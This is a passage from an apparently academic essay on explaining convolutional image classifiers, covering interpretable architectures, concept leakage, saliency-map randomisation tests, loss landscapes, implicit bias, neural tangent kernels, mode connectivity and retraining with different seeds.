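Other researchers have tried to build networks that people can read after ordinary training. Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for doing so in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that an explanation added afterwards can't be completely faithful to the model, because then it would be the model. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when. She also disputes that readable models must be less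 accurate. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 pieces of information, but three short rules, mostly about age and earlier offences, predict equally well.

That example is persuasive for data whose columns already mean something, such as age. Individual pixels have no such meaning, and Rudin concedes that interpretability is much harder to define in computer vision, though she believes some forms of it can be built into vision models without losing accuracy. The difficulty is that a model must first turn pixels into meaningful quantities. In most readable vision models, an ordinary convolutional network does this, and criticisms of these models are largely about that network.

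BagNet limits how much of the image each of its units can depend on. It scores every small region separately for each class, adds up the scores, and picks the class with the highest total. This is close to what the final layer of the digit network does with its 25 patches, except that BagNet treats all positions alike. A map of the region scores is faithful because the model adds up those same scores. But the map shows only how much each region counted. It may show that a patch of fur added a lot to the "dog" score without showing whether the colour or the texture was responsible.

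An ordinary unit in a convolutional network computes the weighted sum w·x. A unit in a B-cos network keeps its weight vector at length 1 and multiplies the sum by |cos(x, w)|^(B−1), where the cosine is near 1 if the input has the same pattern as the weights. With B = 2 and a cosine of 0.5, the weighted sum is halved. Units therefore respond strongly only to inputs that resemble their weights, which pushes training towards weights that look like what they detect. For any one image, the class score is exactly a sum of pixel values, each multiplied by a number, and these numbers tend to resemble the object when displayed as a picture.

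The exactness isn't unique to B-cos, since a network with ReLUs and no biases has it too. Because the numbers change with the image, they don't show what would happen if the image were different. B-cos does make the numbers easier for people to recognise than those from a ReLU network.

### Prototypes

ProtoPNet, which Rudin helped to develop, tries to show what a region resembles. It explains its answers by comparison: this part of the bird looks like that part of a bird in the training set. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, describe how it works. A convolutional network turns each region of the image into a list of numbers, z, and the model compares it with stored lists, p, called prototypes. The similarity is

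log( (‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε) )

where ε is a small constant. A squared distance of 1 gives about 0.7, a squared distance of 9 gives about 0.1, and a perfect match gives a large value that depends on ε. The model takes the highest similarity for each prototype anywhere in the image, and a final layer adds these up with weights. During training, the procedure replaces each prototype with the closest region from a training image of the same class, so that there is always a real picture to show.

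The final sum is easy to follow, but the distance is harder to interpret because the convolutional network determines which regions lie close together, and those regions need not look similar to people. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 papers on such models and found this problem still unresolved. It reproduces a case where ProtoTree, a related model, gave similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to pairs of bird parts that look different to a person. The score also doesn't show whether a match is based on colour, shape or texture.

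Studies with users confirm that the explanations can mislead. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested BagNet, ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and one method for explaining ordinary networks on nearly 1,000 people. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they had to use the explanations to pick the correct one of four predictions, they were right only about 40% of the time in some tests, compared with 25% for guessing. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that *HIVE* asked people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and hid the similarity scores that the models use. These objections weaken the comparison between methods more than they weaken the finding that people believe explanations of wrong answers.

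Better displays help somewhat. In *This Looks Like Those* (2023), people who saw ProtoPNet's explanations were right 51.5% of the time, not significantly better than guessing, while people who saw several example images for each prototype were right 62.1% of the time. In *DisParQ* (2026), 120 people rated whether the images shown for a prototype depicted one consistent part. DisParQ's prototypes, built for large pretrained vision models, got significantly higher ratings than those of PIP-Net, an earlier prototype model. Prototypes are therefore becoming easier to recognise, but a consistent set of pictures doesn't establish that the model matches a new image for the reason a person would give.

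### Concepts that carry more than their names

A concept bottleneck model's explanations use words instead of pictures. Its first part predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as "black wings", and its second part predicts the label from those concepts. Users can correct the model, which Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) describes as a practical advantage in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. For example, a radiologist who notices bone spurs on an X-ray can set that concept to true, and the model then uses the corrected value to predict the label.

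But a concept's value can carry information that its name doesn't describe. Suppose a digit model has the concept "closed loop" and gives it 0.91 for every 6, 0.93 for every 8 and 0.95 for every 9. All three values correctly mean yes, but the second part of the model can identify the digit from the second decimal place. Researchers call this leakage. Formally, a concept leaks information about the label if I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where I measures shared information, Ĉ is the model's value for the concept, C is the true value and Y is the label.

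*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) emphasises that high accuracy on the concepts doesn't rule out leakage. Its test gives a simple classifier only the concepts least related to the label. If the model's values for those concepts predict the label better than the true values do, the model's values must contain extra information about the label.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a harsher test by retraining the model after shuffling the concept labels among the images. The shuffled labels carry no information about the images, so a model that relied only on them should do no better than chance, or 10% accuracy on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset. One existing model that learns without human concept labels showed strong leakage, but the paper's own model showed no sign of it.

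A low leakage score can mislead too. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, a probabilistic version 0.108, and a model called ECBM only 0.002. ECBM's score is low because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, which makes the concepts a worse explanation of its answer.

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks that some leakage is worth having. People can rarely list every concept that matters. If the list for an animal classifier omits scales, a model that uses only the listed concepts will have trouble recognising reptiles. He argues that leakage is benign if the model stays accurate and still improves when users correct its concepts. He adds that if the list is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions.

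The case for accuracy is good, but the last point seems wrong for a model whose second part receives only a yes or no for each concept. Such a model may often be mistaken about reptiles, but the listed concepts still fully determine its answer. They don't explain what makes an animal a reptile, but that is a different question from why the model answered as it did. Anyone asking the second question has reason to care about leakage even when it doesn't reduce accuracy.

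### Testing an explanation by randomising the weights

Most networks in use were not designed to be readable, and people often rely on saliency maps to interpret them. These maps highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered for an answer. The simplest kind shows ∂S/∂x for each pixel x, the rate at which the class score S changes as the pixel gets brighter. Guided backpropagation does the same calculation but sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, which produces cleaner pictures. A user who sees a neat outline of a bird may conclude that the network has learned what birds look like.

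Adebayo and colleagues devised a check for this error. They made a saliency map for a trained network, then replaced the learned weights with random ones layer by layer, from the output down, and remade the map at each step. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same can't explain what the trained network learned. The slope map changed, as did the map from GradCAM, a method that combines the channels of the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same map however many layers they randomized.

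Other methods fell in between. Maps from integrated gradients, which add up slopes between a blank image and the real one, still showed the bird after several blocks of the network were randomized. But the pattern of positive and negative values disappeared almost at once, so anyone who looked only at the magnitude of each pixel's value would have missed the change.

The outlines in a saliency map can come from the architecture. Adebayo and colleagues work this out for a network with one 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a final sum. Each pixel feeds nine ReLUs, and the slope at that pixel is the sum of the filter weights connecting it to the ReLUs that are on. In an even part of the image, the nine ReLUs are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same value. Along an edge, some are on and others off, which gives a different value. The map therefore traces edges even if the filter is random.

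Later work has shown that failing the test is weaker evidence than it first appeared. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains nothing but a digit, so a trained and an untrained network may both correctly highlight it. They made tasks in which they knew the right answer depended on only part of the image, such as paired photographs of an espresso and a baboon in which only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso after training but highlighted both with random weights, so it does depend on the weights, at least on some tasks.

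Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems with the randomisation test. First, a method that returns random noise gets an excellent score, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. Second, the test penalises maps that stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomised, although a faithful map should do so. The lower layers are still intact, and if they don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the lake affect the output. When the researchers covered up the pixels that each method ranked highest, guided backpropagation predicted the effect on the network's output better than the plain slope map, although the slope map does better on the randomisation test.

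Researchers still use the test, but more carefully. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises all layers and drops one of the similarity measures that Binder and colleagues criticised, though noise would still score well on the remaining ones. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that maps from one of its own methods, SplitLRP, hardly changed when the last three layers of an image network were randomised, with similarities of about 0.99 and 1.00. Some similarity is expected when the lower layers are left intact, but the last layers turn features into class scores, so a map that doesn't depend on them can hardly explain why the network chose one class over another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats passing the test as necessary but not sufficient, which is fair if trained and untrained networks should give different maps for the task.

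The same error occurs well beyond saliency maps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that researchers have obtained plausible explanations of random networks from most of the main interpretability methods, including ones that search for features and circuits. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon that appeared to show it responding to human emotions. The paper proposes running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights and checking whether the result for the trained network is clearly stronger. In the paper's test of this on probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a network's activations, some findings disappeared and the measured effects became substantially smaller.

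## What the learning algorithm and the loss landscape explain

The digit network's layout allows many calculations, and training determines which one it performs, so an investigator might study training next. That means studying the learning algorithm and the loss landscape, which is the training error as a function of all the weights. The network's 5,258 weights give a position in this landscape, the loss gives the height, and gradient descent moves downhill. Anyone with the code and the data can compute the height and slope at any position.

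### The case for explaining networks by their training

Lillicrap and Kording argue that people understand neural networks best through the rules by which the networks learn. A trained image classifier has millions of weights, but the code that trains it takes fewer than 100 lines, and students learn to follow it in a course. They write that a compact description is, so far, "necessary for what we would call a meaningful understanding". For example, tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player can avoid ever losing by following three rules. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well.

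They expect trained networks to be more like Go, because the world that networks learn about is full of arbitrary facts. In 2019 researchers could not readily compress ImageNet networks below about 100,000 weights, or turn even MNIST networks into something readable. The training recipe is also more useful in practice. Someone who has it can change the network or build one for a new task, while someone with only the weights can do little beyond the original task.

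The evidence about compression concerns copies of a whole network that perform as well as the original. The question of why the digit network confuses 4s with 9s might have a short answer even if no short copy of the network exists. Lillicrap and Kording also allow that people may one day find an intermediate language that describes trained networks compactly. They describe the state of understanding in 2019 and don't claim that knowing the recipe reveals how a network tells cats from dogs.

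Others have since made stronger claims for the importance of training. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, writes that, to a great degree, "understanding neural networks is understanding their optimization". Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe trained models as snapshots of a process. They grant that it is useful to ask why a model gave a certain output, but they think it is more scientific to ask why the model developed that behaviour. An account of the process can apply to every model it produces.

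Biderman and colleagues would measure progress by three abilities: predicting a property of a model before training ends, intervening when training goes wrong, and designing training that reliably produces a chosen property. They add that none of these is enough alone. A researcher can predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or produce it by trying settings until one works, without understanding why it arises.

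*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) predicts a theory that resembles physics and proposes calling it learning mechanics. The paper attributes the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity, since researchers know the equations of training and can record every weight at every step.

In a valley of the loss landscape with curvature h, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last. When researchers train typical networks on the full dataset at every step, the largest curvature rises until it is near 2/η and then stays there. With a learning rate of 0.1, it should settle near 20. This predicts where in the landscape training will take a network, but the prediction is the same for a network that reads digits and one that recognises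 birds.

Simon and colleagues accept this kind of limit. They expect learning mechanics to be "too low-level to answer important questions of semantic meaning on its own" and want it used alongside the study of features and circuits. Still, mathematicians have proved a good deal about training, and some of their results seem as if they should determine what a network does.

### A landscape with one minimum

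The simplest guarantee applies to a strictly convex loss. A loss is strictly convex if, for any two different settings of the weights, the loss at every point between them is below the straight line joining their losses. Such a loss can't have two minima, because if two settings shared the lowest loss, the setting halfway between them would have a lower one. When a minimum exists, gradient descent with suitable steps approaches it from any starting weights, so the seed doesn't affect where training ends.

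A classifier with two weights shows how much this guarantee explains. Its input is a pair of numbers, or cues: x₁ might measure an object's shape and x₂ its colour. The classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers + if the score is positive and − if it is negative. It is trained on two examples, (1, 2) labelled + and (−1, −2) labelled −, with the logistic loss, which is the two-class version of the digit network's loss.

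We can write any pair of weights as

w = c(1, 2) + a(2, −1)

The vectors (1, 2) and (2, −1) are at right angles, so the score on the first example is 5c and the score on the second is −5c. The average loss is log(1 + e^(−5c)), which does not depend on a. Every gradient step therefore moves the weights along (1, 2), which raises c and leaves a at the initial value set by the seed.

Now suppose the classifier meets (1, −2), an object with the shape of one class and the colour of the other. This is an off-distribution input, because in training the two cues always agreed. Its score is

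(c + 2a) − 2(2c − a) = −3c + 4a

The table shows three starting points, each trained until the loss is 0.01, which happens at c = 0.92.

| Starting weights | a | Weights after training | Score on (1, 2) | Score on (1, −2) | Answer on (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 1 | (2.92, 0.84) | 4.60 | 1.24 | + |
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0.92, 1.84) | 4.60 | −2.76 | − |
| (−2, 1) | −1 | (−1.08, 2.84) | 4.60 | −6.76 | − |

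The three classifiers give identical outputs on the training data, so their losses are equal. But when shape and colour conflict, the first classifies by shape and the others by colour.

This loss is convex but not strictly convex, because it is flat in the direction of a. Adding a small penalty on the size of the weights, (λ/2)‖w‖², makes the minimum unique. The penalty equals (5λ/2)(c² + a²), which for any c is smallest at a = 0. Training now reaches the same minimum from every seed. The score on (1, −2) is then −3c, so colour always determines the predicted class.

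But colour wins only because of its units. If we record colour in units four times as large, the examples become (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5). The unique minimum then lies along (1, 0.5), and the conflicting input, now (1, −0.5), gets a score of 0.75c, so shape wins although the objects are the same. More generally, if the first example is (1, s), the score on (1, −s) is c(1 − s²), which changes sign at s = 1. The penalty favours the cue with larger numbers because that cue needs a smaller weight to produce the same score. Even in this example, where the loss landscape is completely understood, the behaviour depends on the data and, without the penalty, on the seed.

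### Which solution gradient descent reaches

Without the penalty, the two-cue loss has no finite minimum, because a larger c always lowers it a little. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts this with linear regression, in which a model with more weights than it needs has a set of finite solutions. When a line can separate the classes, the weights grow forever and only their direction can settle. Implicit bias is the tendency of a learning algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well.

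Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved which direction it is. After t steps the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The direction of ŵ is the maximum-margin solution, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. The theorem holds from any starting weights, but it assumes a linear classifier, classes that a line can separate, a sufficiently small fixed learning rate and a loss whose slope dies away exponentially, as the logistic loss does.

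In the two-cue example ŵ is (1, 2)/5, so c grows like (log t)/5 while a stays fixed. Eventually c outweighs any a, and the classifier answers − on the conflicting input whatever the seed. But with a learning rate of 0.1, a classifier that starts at (2, −1) reaches a loss of 0.01 after about 200 steps and changes its answer only after about 1,600. One that starts at (6, −3) changes its answer only after nearly a billion steps, when the loss is about two billionths. If training stops at a sensible point, the classifier's answer therefore still depends on the seed.

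The direction also depends on the algorithm and the loss. Soudry and colleagues point out that Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes, has a different bias. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) showed that the maximum-margin result fails for losses that decay too slowly.

The results are weaker for deeper networks. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) reviews them. The main theorem covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a factor α multiplies the scores by a fixed power of α. ReLU networks, including convolutional ones, are homogeneous if they have no skip connections and no biases after the first layer. The digit network would be homogeneous without the 26 biases in its second stage and final layer.

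If such a network reaches a low enough loss and training continues forever in tiny steps, the direction of its weights approaches a KKT point, which satisfies certain necessary conditions for a maximum margin but need not be the maximum, or even a local one. Fidle's network trained for three minutes and ended with a loss of 0.11, so a theorem about endless training describes it only roughly at best.

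*Position* (2026), a paper on research methods and not the one by Biderman and colleagues, cites some evidence that the rough guide is useful. The margins of convolutional networks trained on MNIST and on small colour photographs kept increasing as the theory predicts.

A large margin can help explain why a network does well on new images of the same kind. Vardi reports that researchers have proved limits on the error of networks with large margins, but that it is unclear whether these limits are tight enough to be useful with realistic amounts of data. A margin doesn't identify the cue that the network relies on. In the two-cue example, the maximum-margin solution favours colour because colour is recorded in larger numbers, which is also why the penalty favours it.

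The bias also depends on the architecture. Vardi describes results for linear networks, which have no ReLUs and so compute only weighted sums of their inputs, whatever their layout. When trained on the same separable data, a fully connected linear network approaches the ordinary maximum-margin solution, while a linear convolutional network tends towards a solution that uses few spatial frequencies, or rates of repetition across the image. The learning algorithm alone therefore doesn't determine the bias, even among networks that can represent the same functions.

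### Very wide networks

Another way to obtain guarantees for deep networks is to make their layers extremely wide. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied fully connected networks in the limit where the number of neurons in each hidden layer goes to infinity. They assumed a smooth activation function, which rules out ReLU, though they doubted that the assumption was necessary. Their central quantity, for a network with output f and weights w₁, w₂ and so on, is

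Θ(x, x′) = Σₚ (∂f(x)/∂wₚ) · (∂f(x′)/∂wₚ)

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a small training step on the input x′ changes the output on the input x. In a network of ordinary size, the kernel depends on the random seed and changes as the network trains. Jacot and colleagues proved that in the limit of infinite width, it is the same for every seed and stays fixed during training. Training then follows a simple equation, and if the loss is convex in the outputs and the kernel is positive definite, gradient descent brings the loss to its lowest possible value.

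Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, worked out what such a network does on inputs outside the training set. Let X be the training inputs, Y their labels and f₀ the network before training. After long training with a squared-error loss, the output on a new input x is

f(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ Y + [ f₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ f₀(X) ]

where Θ⁻¹ is the inverse of the table of kernel values between training inputs. The first term is the same for every seed. The bracket is 0 on the training inputs but usually not elsewhere, so part of the random starting network survives in the answers to new inputs. Over many seeds the answers follow a bell curve.

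The two-cue classifier fits this formula exactly because its score is already linear in the weights. After training with squared error on the input (1, 2) with target y, its score on (1, −2) is −0.6y + 4a, where 4a is the bracketed term in the formula. The seed's contribution does not fade however long training continues, because the weights can converge to finite values under a regression loss.

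The first term of the formula offers a kind of explanation. It is a weighted sum of training labels, with weights that depend on how closely the new input resembles each training input according to the kernel. A doctor gives a similar explanation when saying that a patient's symptoms match those of earlier patients. For MNIST the sum would have 60,000 terms, but one could list the largest.

The theorem applies where there are no learned features to explain. Simon and colleagues note that in this limit a network's hidden activations barely change during training. Each weight moves by a negligible amount, but the many small changes add up to a large change in the output. Lee and colleagues found close agreement between the theory and some networks of practical size, including a wide convolutional one, so the limit has some practical relevance. But a theory in which hidden units stay close to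 their random initialization can't explain how a unit came to detect curves.

Whether training falls into this regime can depend on a single constant. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the learner's output by 0.1, its weights grew and lined up with those of the three units. When they multiplied the output by 30, the loss still fell but the weights hardly moved. Researchers have since found a different way to take the infinite limit that lets features develop. The mathematics of this limit is harder, and Simon and colleagues list simple, solvable models of deep, nonlinear learning among the field's open problems.

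### Reordered channels and connected valleys

A convolutional network also has many settings of the weights that compute the same function. Take the digit network's first two filters and exchange them, biases included. Then exchange the second-stage weights that read from them. Every later activation is the same as before. The eight first-stage channels can stand in 8! orders and the 16 second-stage channels in 16!, which makes

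8! × 16! ≈ 8 × 10¹⁷

orderings that give identical scores on every image. Søgaard makes a similar point about a layer with n weights and counts n! equivalent arrangements, but one can only reorder whole units. The first stage has 72 weights, without its biases, and 8! orderings, not 72!.

Equivalent settings also form continuous families. Doubling a first-stage filter and its bias doubles the activations in the filter's output channel, because ReLU and max pooling preserve positive scaling. Halving the weights applied to that channel cancels the change.

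Because of these symmetries, the digit network's loss isn't strictly convex. Reordering the channels of the best network gives an equally good network with different weights, and a strictly convex loss can't have two minima. A penalty on the size of the weights doesn't remove these symmetries, since reordering leaves that size unchanged.

They also mean that a network's position in the landscape is a poor description of what it does. Two networks can be far apart and behave identically, whereas in the two-cue example, classifiers with the same loss behave differently. A statement such as "channel 3 detects loops" depends on how the channels are ordered, but some channel detects loops under any ordering.

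In 2018 two groups found that they could join separately trained networks by a simple curve along which the loss stays almost constant, a phenomenon known as mode connectivity. Researchers had long pictured such networks, wrongly, as sitting in separate valleys with high ground between them. *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018) describes a method that fixes the curve's two ends at the trained networks and uses gradient descent to adjust its bends, minimising the average loss along it. The method worked even when the two networks were trained with different batch sizes or learning algorithms.

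This is mostly an experimental finding. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) describes an earlier proof of a form of connectivity for linear networks and for ReLU networks with one extremely wide hidden layer. *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets* (2019) gives an example of a two-layer network in which some of the best solutions have no low-loss path between them. So low-loss paths seem to connect the networks that gradient descent typically finds, but not all good networks. Yunis, writing in September 2026, thinks the theories so far don't account for this.

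*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that straight low-loss paths typically don't exist between raw weights but often appear once researchers allow for symmetries. A difference in filter order could explain why a straight path fails. Suppose one digit network has an edge detector with rows −1, 0, 1 as its first filter and the mirror image 1, 0, −1 as its second, and another network has the same two filters in the other order. Halfway along the straight line between the networks, both filters are 0, so neither detects edges.

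Researchers have conjectured that a straight path would join almost any two trained networks if their units were put in matching order. According to *BUMP* (2026), the first successful demonstrations needed a particular kind of normalisation and networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual, and later work extended them to other kinds of normalisation.

Even if all these networks lie in one connected valley, they are not the same network for practical purposes. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) emphasises that the points along a connecting curve are different functions, which make different predictions on test inputs, not just reordered copies of one network.

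In the two-cue example, a straight line connects (2.92, 0.84) to (−1.08, 2.84), and the loss is 0.01 everywhere along it. About 15% of the way along this line, the answer on the conflicting input changes from + to −. A researcher who measured only the training loss would not detect this change.

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) found that when no straight low-loss path joins two networks, they tend to rely on different mechanisms, meaning that they ignore different changes to the input. The absence of such a path can therefore be a sign that two equally accurate networks work differently, but it doesn't identify either mechanism. As the two-cue line shows, a level straight path doesn't prove that the mechanisms are the same.

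### A network drawn at random

Søgaard argues that training history can't explain a network's outputs at all. Suppose training produces network A. Because starting weights are random, a computer might by extraordinary luck draw network B, which has exactly the same weights but has never seen any data. A and B do the same arithmetic on every image, so experts who inspect them can explain the outputs of one as well as those of the other. Since only A has a training history, Søgaard's argument concludes that this history can't be what makes a network's outputs intelligible or unintelligible.

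The argument doesn't depend on drawing a trained network's weights at random, which is extremely unlikely. With 32 bits for each weight, the digit network has more than 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, and in the many programs that start every bias at exactly 0, the chance of drawing a trained network is nil. The argument needs only two networks with equal weights and different histories, or one network whose history is lost. Anyone can produce a network with a lost history by copying a file of weights and deleting the records.

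A better objection is that experts who know A's history know more about A. If they know that it learned from handwritten digits, they will look for strokes and loops rather than fur. This is true, and it makes history a valuable source of hypotheses. But whatever they then find in A's weights will also be true of B. If they expect channel 3 to detect loops because of A's history, and it responds to straight lines instead, their hypothesis is wrong. Søgaard's argument still holds, so long as we read it as a claim about what makes an explanation of an output correct, and not about how people come to think of it.

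He still treats history as important for training-opacity, which is entirely about how a network reached its final state. A and B differ completely in this respect, since A's weights came from thousands of updates and B's from a lucky draw. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about how the network reads a 7 and still give different, correct answers about where its weights came from.

### Why reproducing a network doesn't explain it

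Determinism suggests an opposing argument. The training recipe, data and seed together determine the network's weights, and the weights determine its scores, and so its answer, for any image. It may seem that whatever determines an answer must also explain it.

Running the training again produces a second copy of the network. The copy will read the scrawl as a 7, just as the original did, but we will know no more about why. The account of training also includes every training image and every update without identifying the ones that mattered. We would give exactly the same account to explain why the network misread some other scrawl as a 1.

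The account also isn't compact, though compactness was what made training attractive as an explanation. The recipe is short, but the MNIST training images contain about 47 million pixel values, roughly 9,000 for each weight of the digit network. Lillicrap and Kording concede that people can't communicate such data in any straightforward way, since a person who heard the contents of every image read out would not grasp them as a whole. A person can understand a page of code, but the code doesn't determine the weights without the training data, which is far larger than the network it is meant to explain.

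In the two-cue example, by contrast, recipe, data and seed do explain the behaviour. The first classifier answers + on (1, −2) because its score is −3c + 4a, training had raised c only to 0.92, and the seed had set a to 1. An a below 0.69, or another thousand or so steps of training, would have changed the answer. We know this from the short derivation, which shows how the score depends on the recipe, data and seed. Nobody has such a derivation for the digit network, so we would have to train it again to find out what it would have answered with another seed.

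Because this difference is one of degree, Simon and colleagues could reply that physicists once had no short derivations for gases either, and that a mature theory might supply them for networks. It might, but the derivation would have to include whatever the network uses to recognise a 7. The cues in the two-cue example were named from the start, whereas theorists would first have to find the cues in an image. Simon and colleagues themselves remark that it is hard to write down a function of pixels that tells dogs from cats.

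### What the history is good for

The best argument for studying training is that it explains how a mechanism arose, which studthe finished network may not show. People often need that explanation, because a mechanism may look arbitrary without it. Biderman and colleagues give the example of selective units, which respond mainly to images of one class. Researchers first thought these units were a promising route to interpretability. Experiments then showed that the units made networks perform worse, and a later study explained them as a remnant of early training, which inspecting the final weights alone would not have revealed.

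Knowing a network's history also helps people who want to change it. In the pneumonia case, knowing how hospitals had treated asthma patients showed what was wrong with the data. The two-cue classifier is easy to repair once we know that shape and colour never conflicted in its training examples. Adding the example (1, −2) with the label + leaves no direction in which the loss is flat, and the maximum-margin solution becomes (1, 0), which uses shape alone. Someone who knew only the final weights could see that the classifier used colour, but not that one more example would make it stop using colour.

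Simon and colleagues compare their theory's role to that of evolution in biology, which explains structures that would otherwise be puzzling. The comparison is good, and it also shows the limits of their claim. William Harvey worked out in 1628 that the heart pumps blood around the body, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory. Evolution later helped to explain why animals have hearts, but it did not replace Harvey's account, and biologists needed some such account before they could ask how the heart had evolved. Similarly, researchers had to find selective units and test their effect before anyone could trace the units to early training.

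Whether to average over seeds depends on which network one wants to explain. Biderman and colleagues observe that averaging over seeds is a decision to treat the differences between them as noise. That is often sensible for a theory of training, but a bank that reads cheques uses one network, trained from one seed. In the two-cue example, the classifier's average score on the conflicting input is negative over many seeds with starting points centred on zero, but the classifier that started at (2, −1) outputs +.

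## Retraining with one thing changed: hyperparameters, seed and data

Researchers have to retrain a network that classifies photographs to find out how another seed or setting would have changed it. They change one setting, the seed or something in the data, keep everything else the same, and compare the resulting networks. The comparison shows which choices made a difference, though not how any of the networks works. Such comparisons have shown that some well-known claims about what convolutional networks learn apply to one way of training them rather than to convolutional networks in general.

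### Comparing the retrained networks

D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, retrain a model several times with a small change, such as a new seed, and check that all the versions do about equally well on ordinary test data. They then stress-test these versions on off-distribution inputs that suit the application. If the versions differ there, the model is underspecified, meaning that good performance on ordinary data does not determine which of several behaviours training will produce.

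Before drawing that conclusion, they check how large the differences are, whether they are systematic, and whether ordinary accuracy predicts them. If it did, one could keep the most accurate version. Ordinary accuracy hardly predicted the differences in one case, where they built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from people's genes. The models were all about equally accurate on British test subjects. On subjects classed as "non-British", their accuracy varied far more, and its rank correlation with accuracy on the British subjects was only 0.135.

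Comparing the insides of two networks takes more care, because retraining can put the same detector in a different channel. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, avoid this problem by comparing distances between images. They show a network 1,000 test images, record one layer's activations for each, and compute the distance between the activations for every pair of images. This gives 499,500 distances, which stay the same if the channels are reordered. They do the same with a second network and square the correlation between the two sets of distances. The result, which they call representational consistency, is 100% if both layers arrange the images the same way and 0% if the arrangements are unrelated.

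This figure depends heavily on the distance measure. For the last layer of one small network, consistency between versions was 44% with correlation distance, which ignores the overall strength of the activations, and 74% with Euclidean distance.

A figure like 44% is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Mehrer and colleagues trained further networks on completely different photographs of the same categories, and found that a new seed lowered consistency about as much as a new set of photographs did. Sun and Toneva (*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, 2026) compare a network with altered copies of itself. They change only parts that have no effect on the task, so the copies must still work in the same way. If a second network resembles these copies as closely as the first one does, they conclude that the two networks work alike.

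Sun and Toneva tested this on six hand-written programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. All six are written as transformers, the type of network behind language models. The researchers made 100 variants of each program, all at least 96% accurate. The similarity score averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs, so it can distinguish between methods even when their accuracy is similarly high.

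The rarer the behaviour one wants to catch, the more runs one needs. If a fraction q of seeds produces some behaviour, the chance that n runs all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. Ten runs have an 11% chance of missing a behaviour that a fifth of seeds produce, and it takes 14 runs to bring this below 5%. For a behaviour that a tenth of seeds produce, it takes 29 runs to get below 5%. Counting pairs of networks can make the evidence look stronger than it is, because ten networks make 45 pairs but one odd network affects nine of them.

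Training once with the old setting and once with the new can be misleading. Mehrer and colleagues trained ten copies of the All-CNN-C network that differed only in their starting weights, and the networks' accuracies ranged from 84.4% to 85.9%. A one-point gain after changing the learning rate, measured with one run per setting, could therefore come entirely from the seed.

### What a list of hyperparameters is good for

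The settings for All-CNN-C are typical of what researchers publish. The network has nine convolutional layers with between 10 and 192 filters each. Training made 350 passes over 50,000 images in batches of 128, starting from a learning rate of 0.01. A reader can use these settings to calculate the number of updates (about 137,000), estimate the computation required, and repeat the run, but not to learn what any of the 192 filters in the sixth layer detects.

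Some settings have a regular effect on what a network learns, and researchers discover it by changing them. One example is data augmentation, which means altering the training images at random, for instance by cropping or blurring them, so that the network rarely receives exactly the same picture twice. People choose the alterations and their strength, so these count as hyperparameters, though they work by changing the data.

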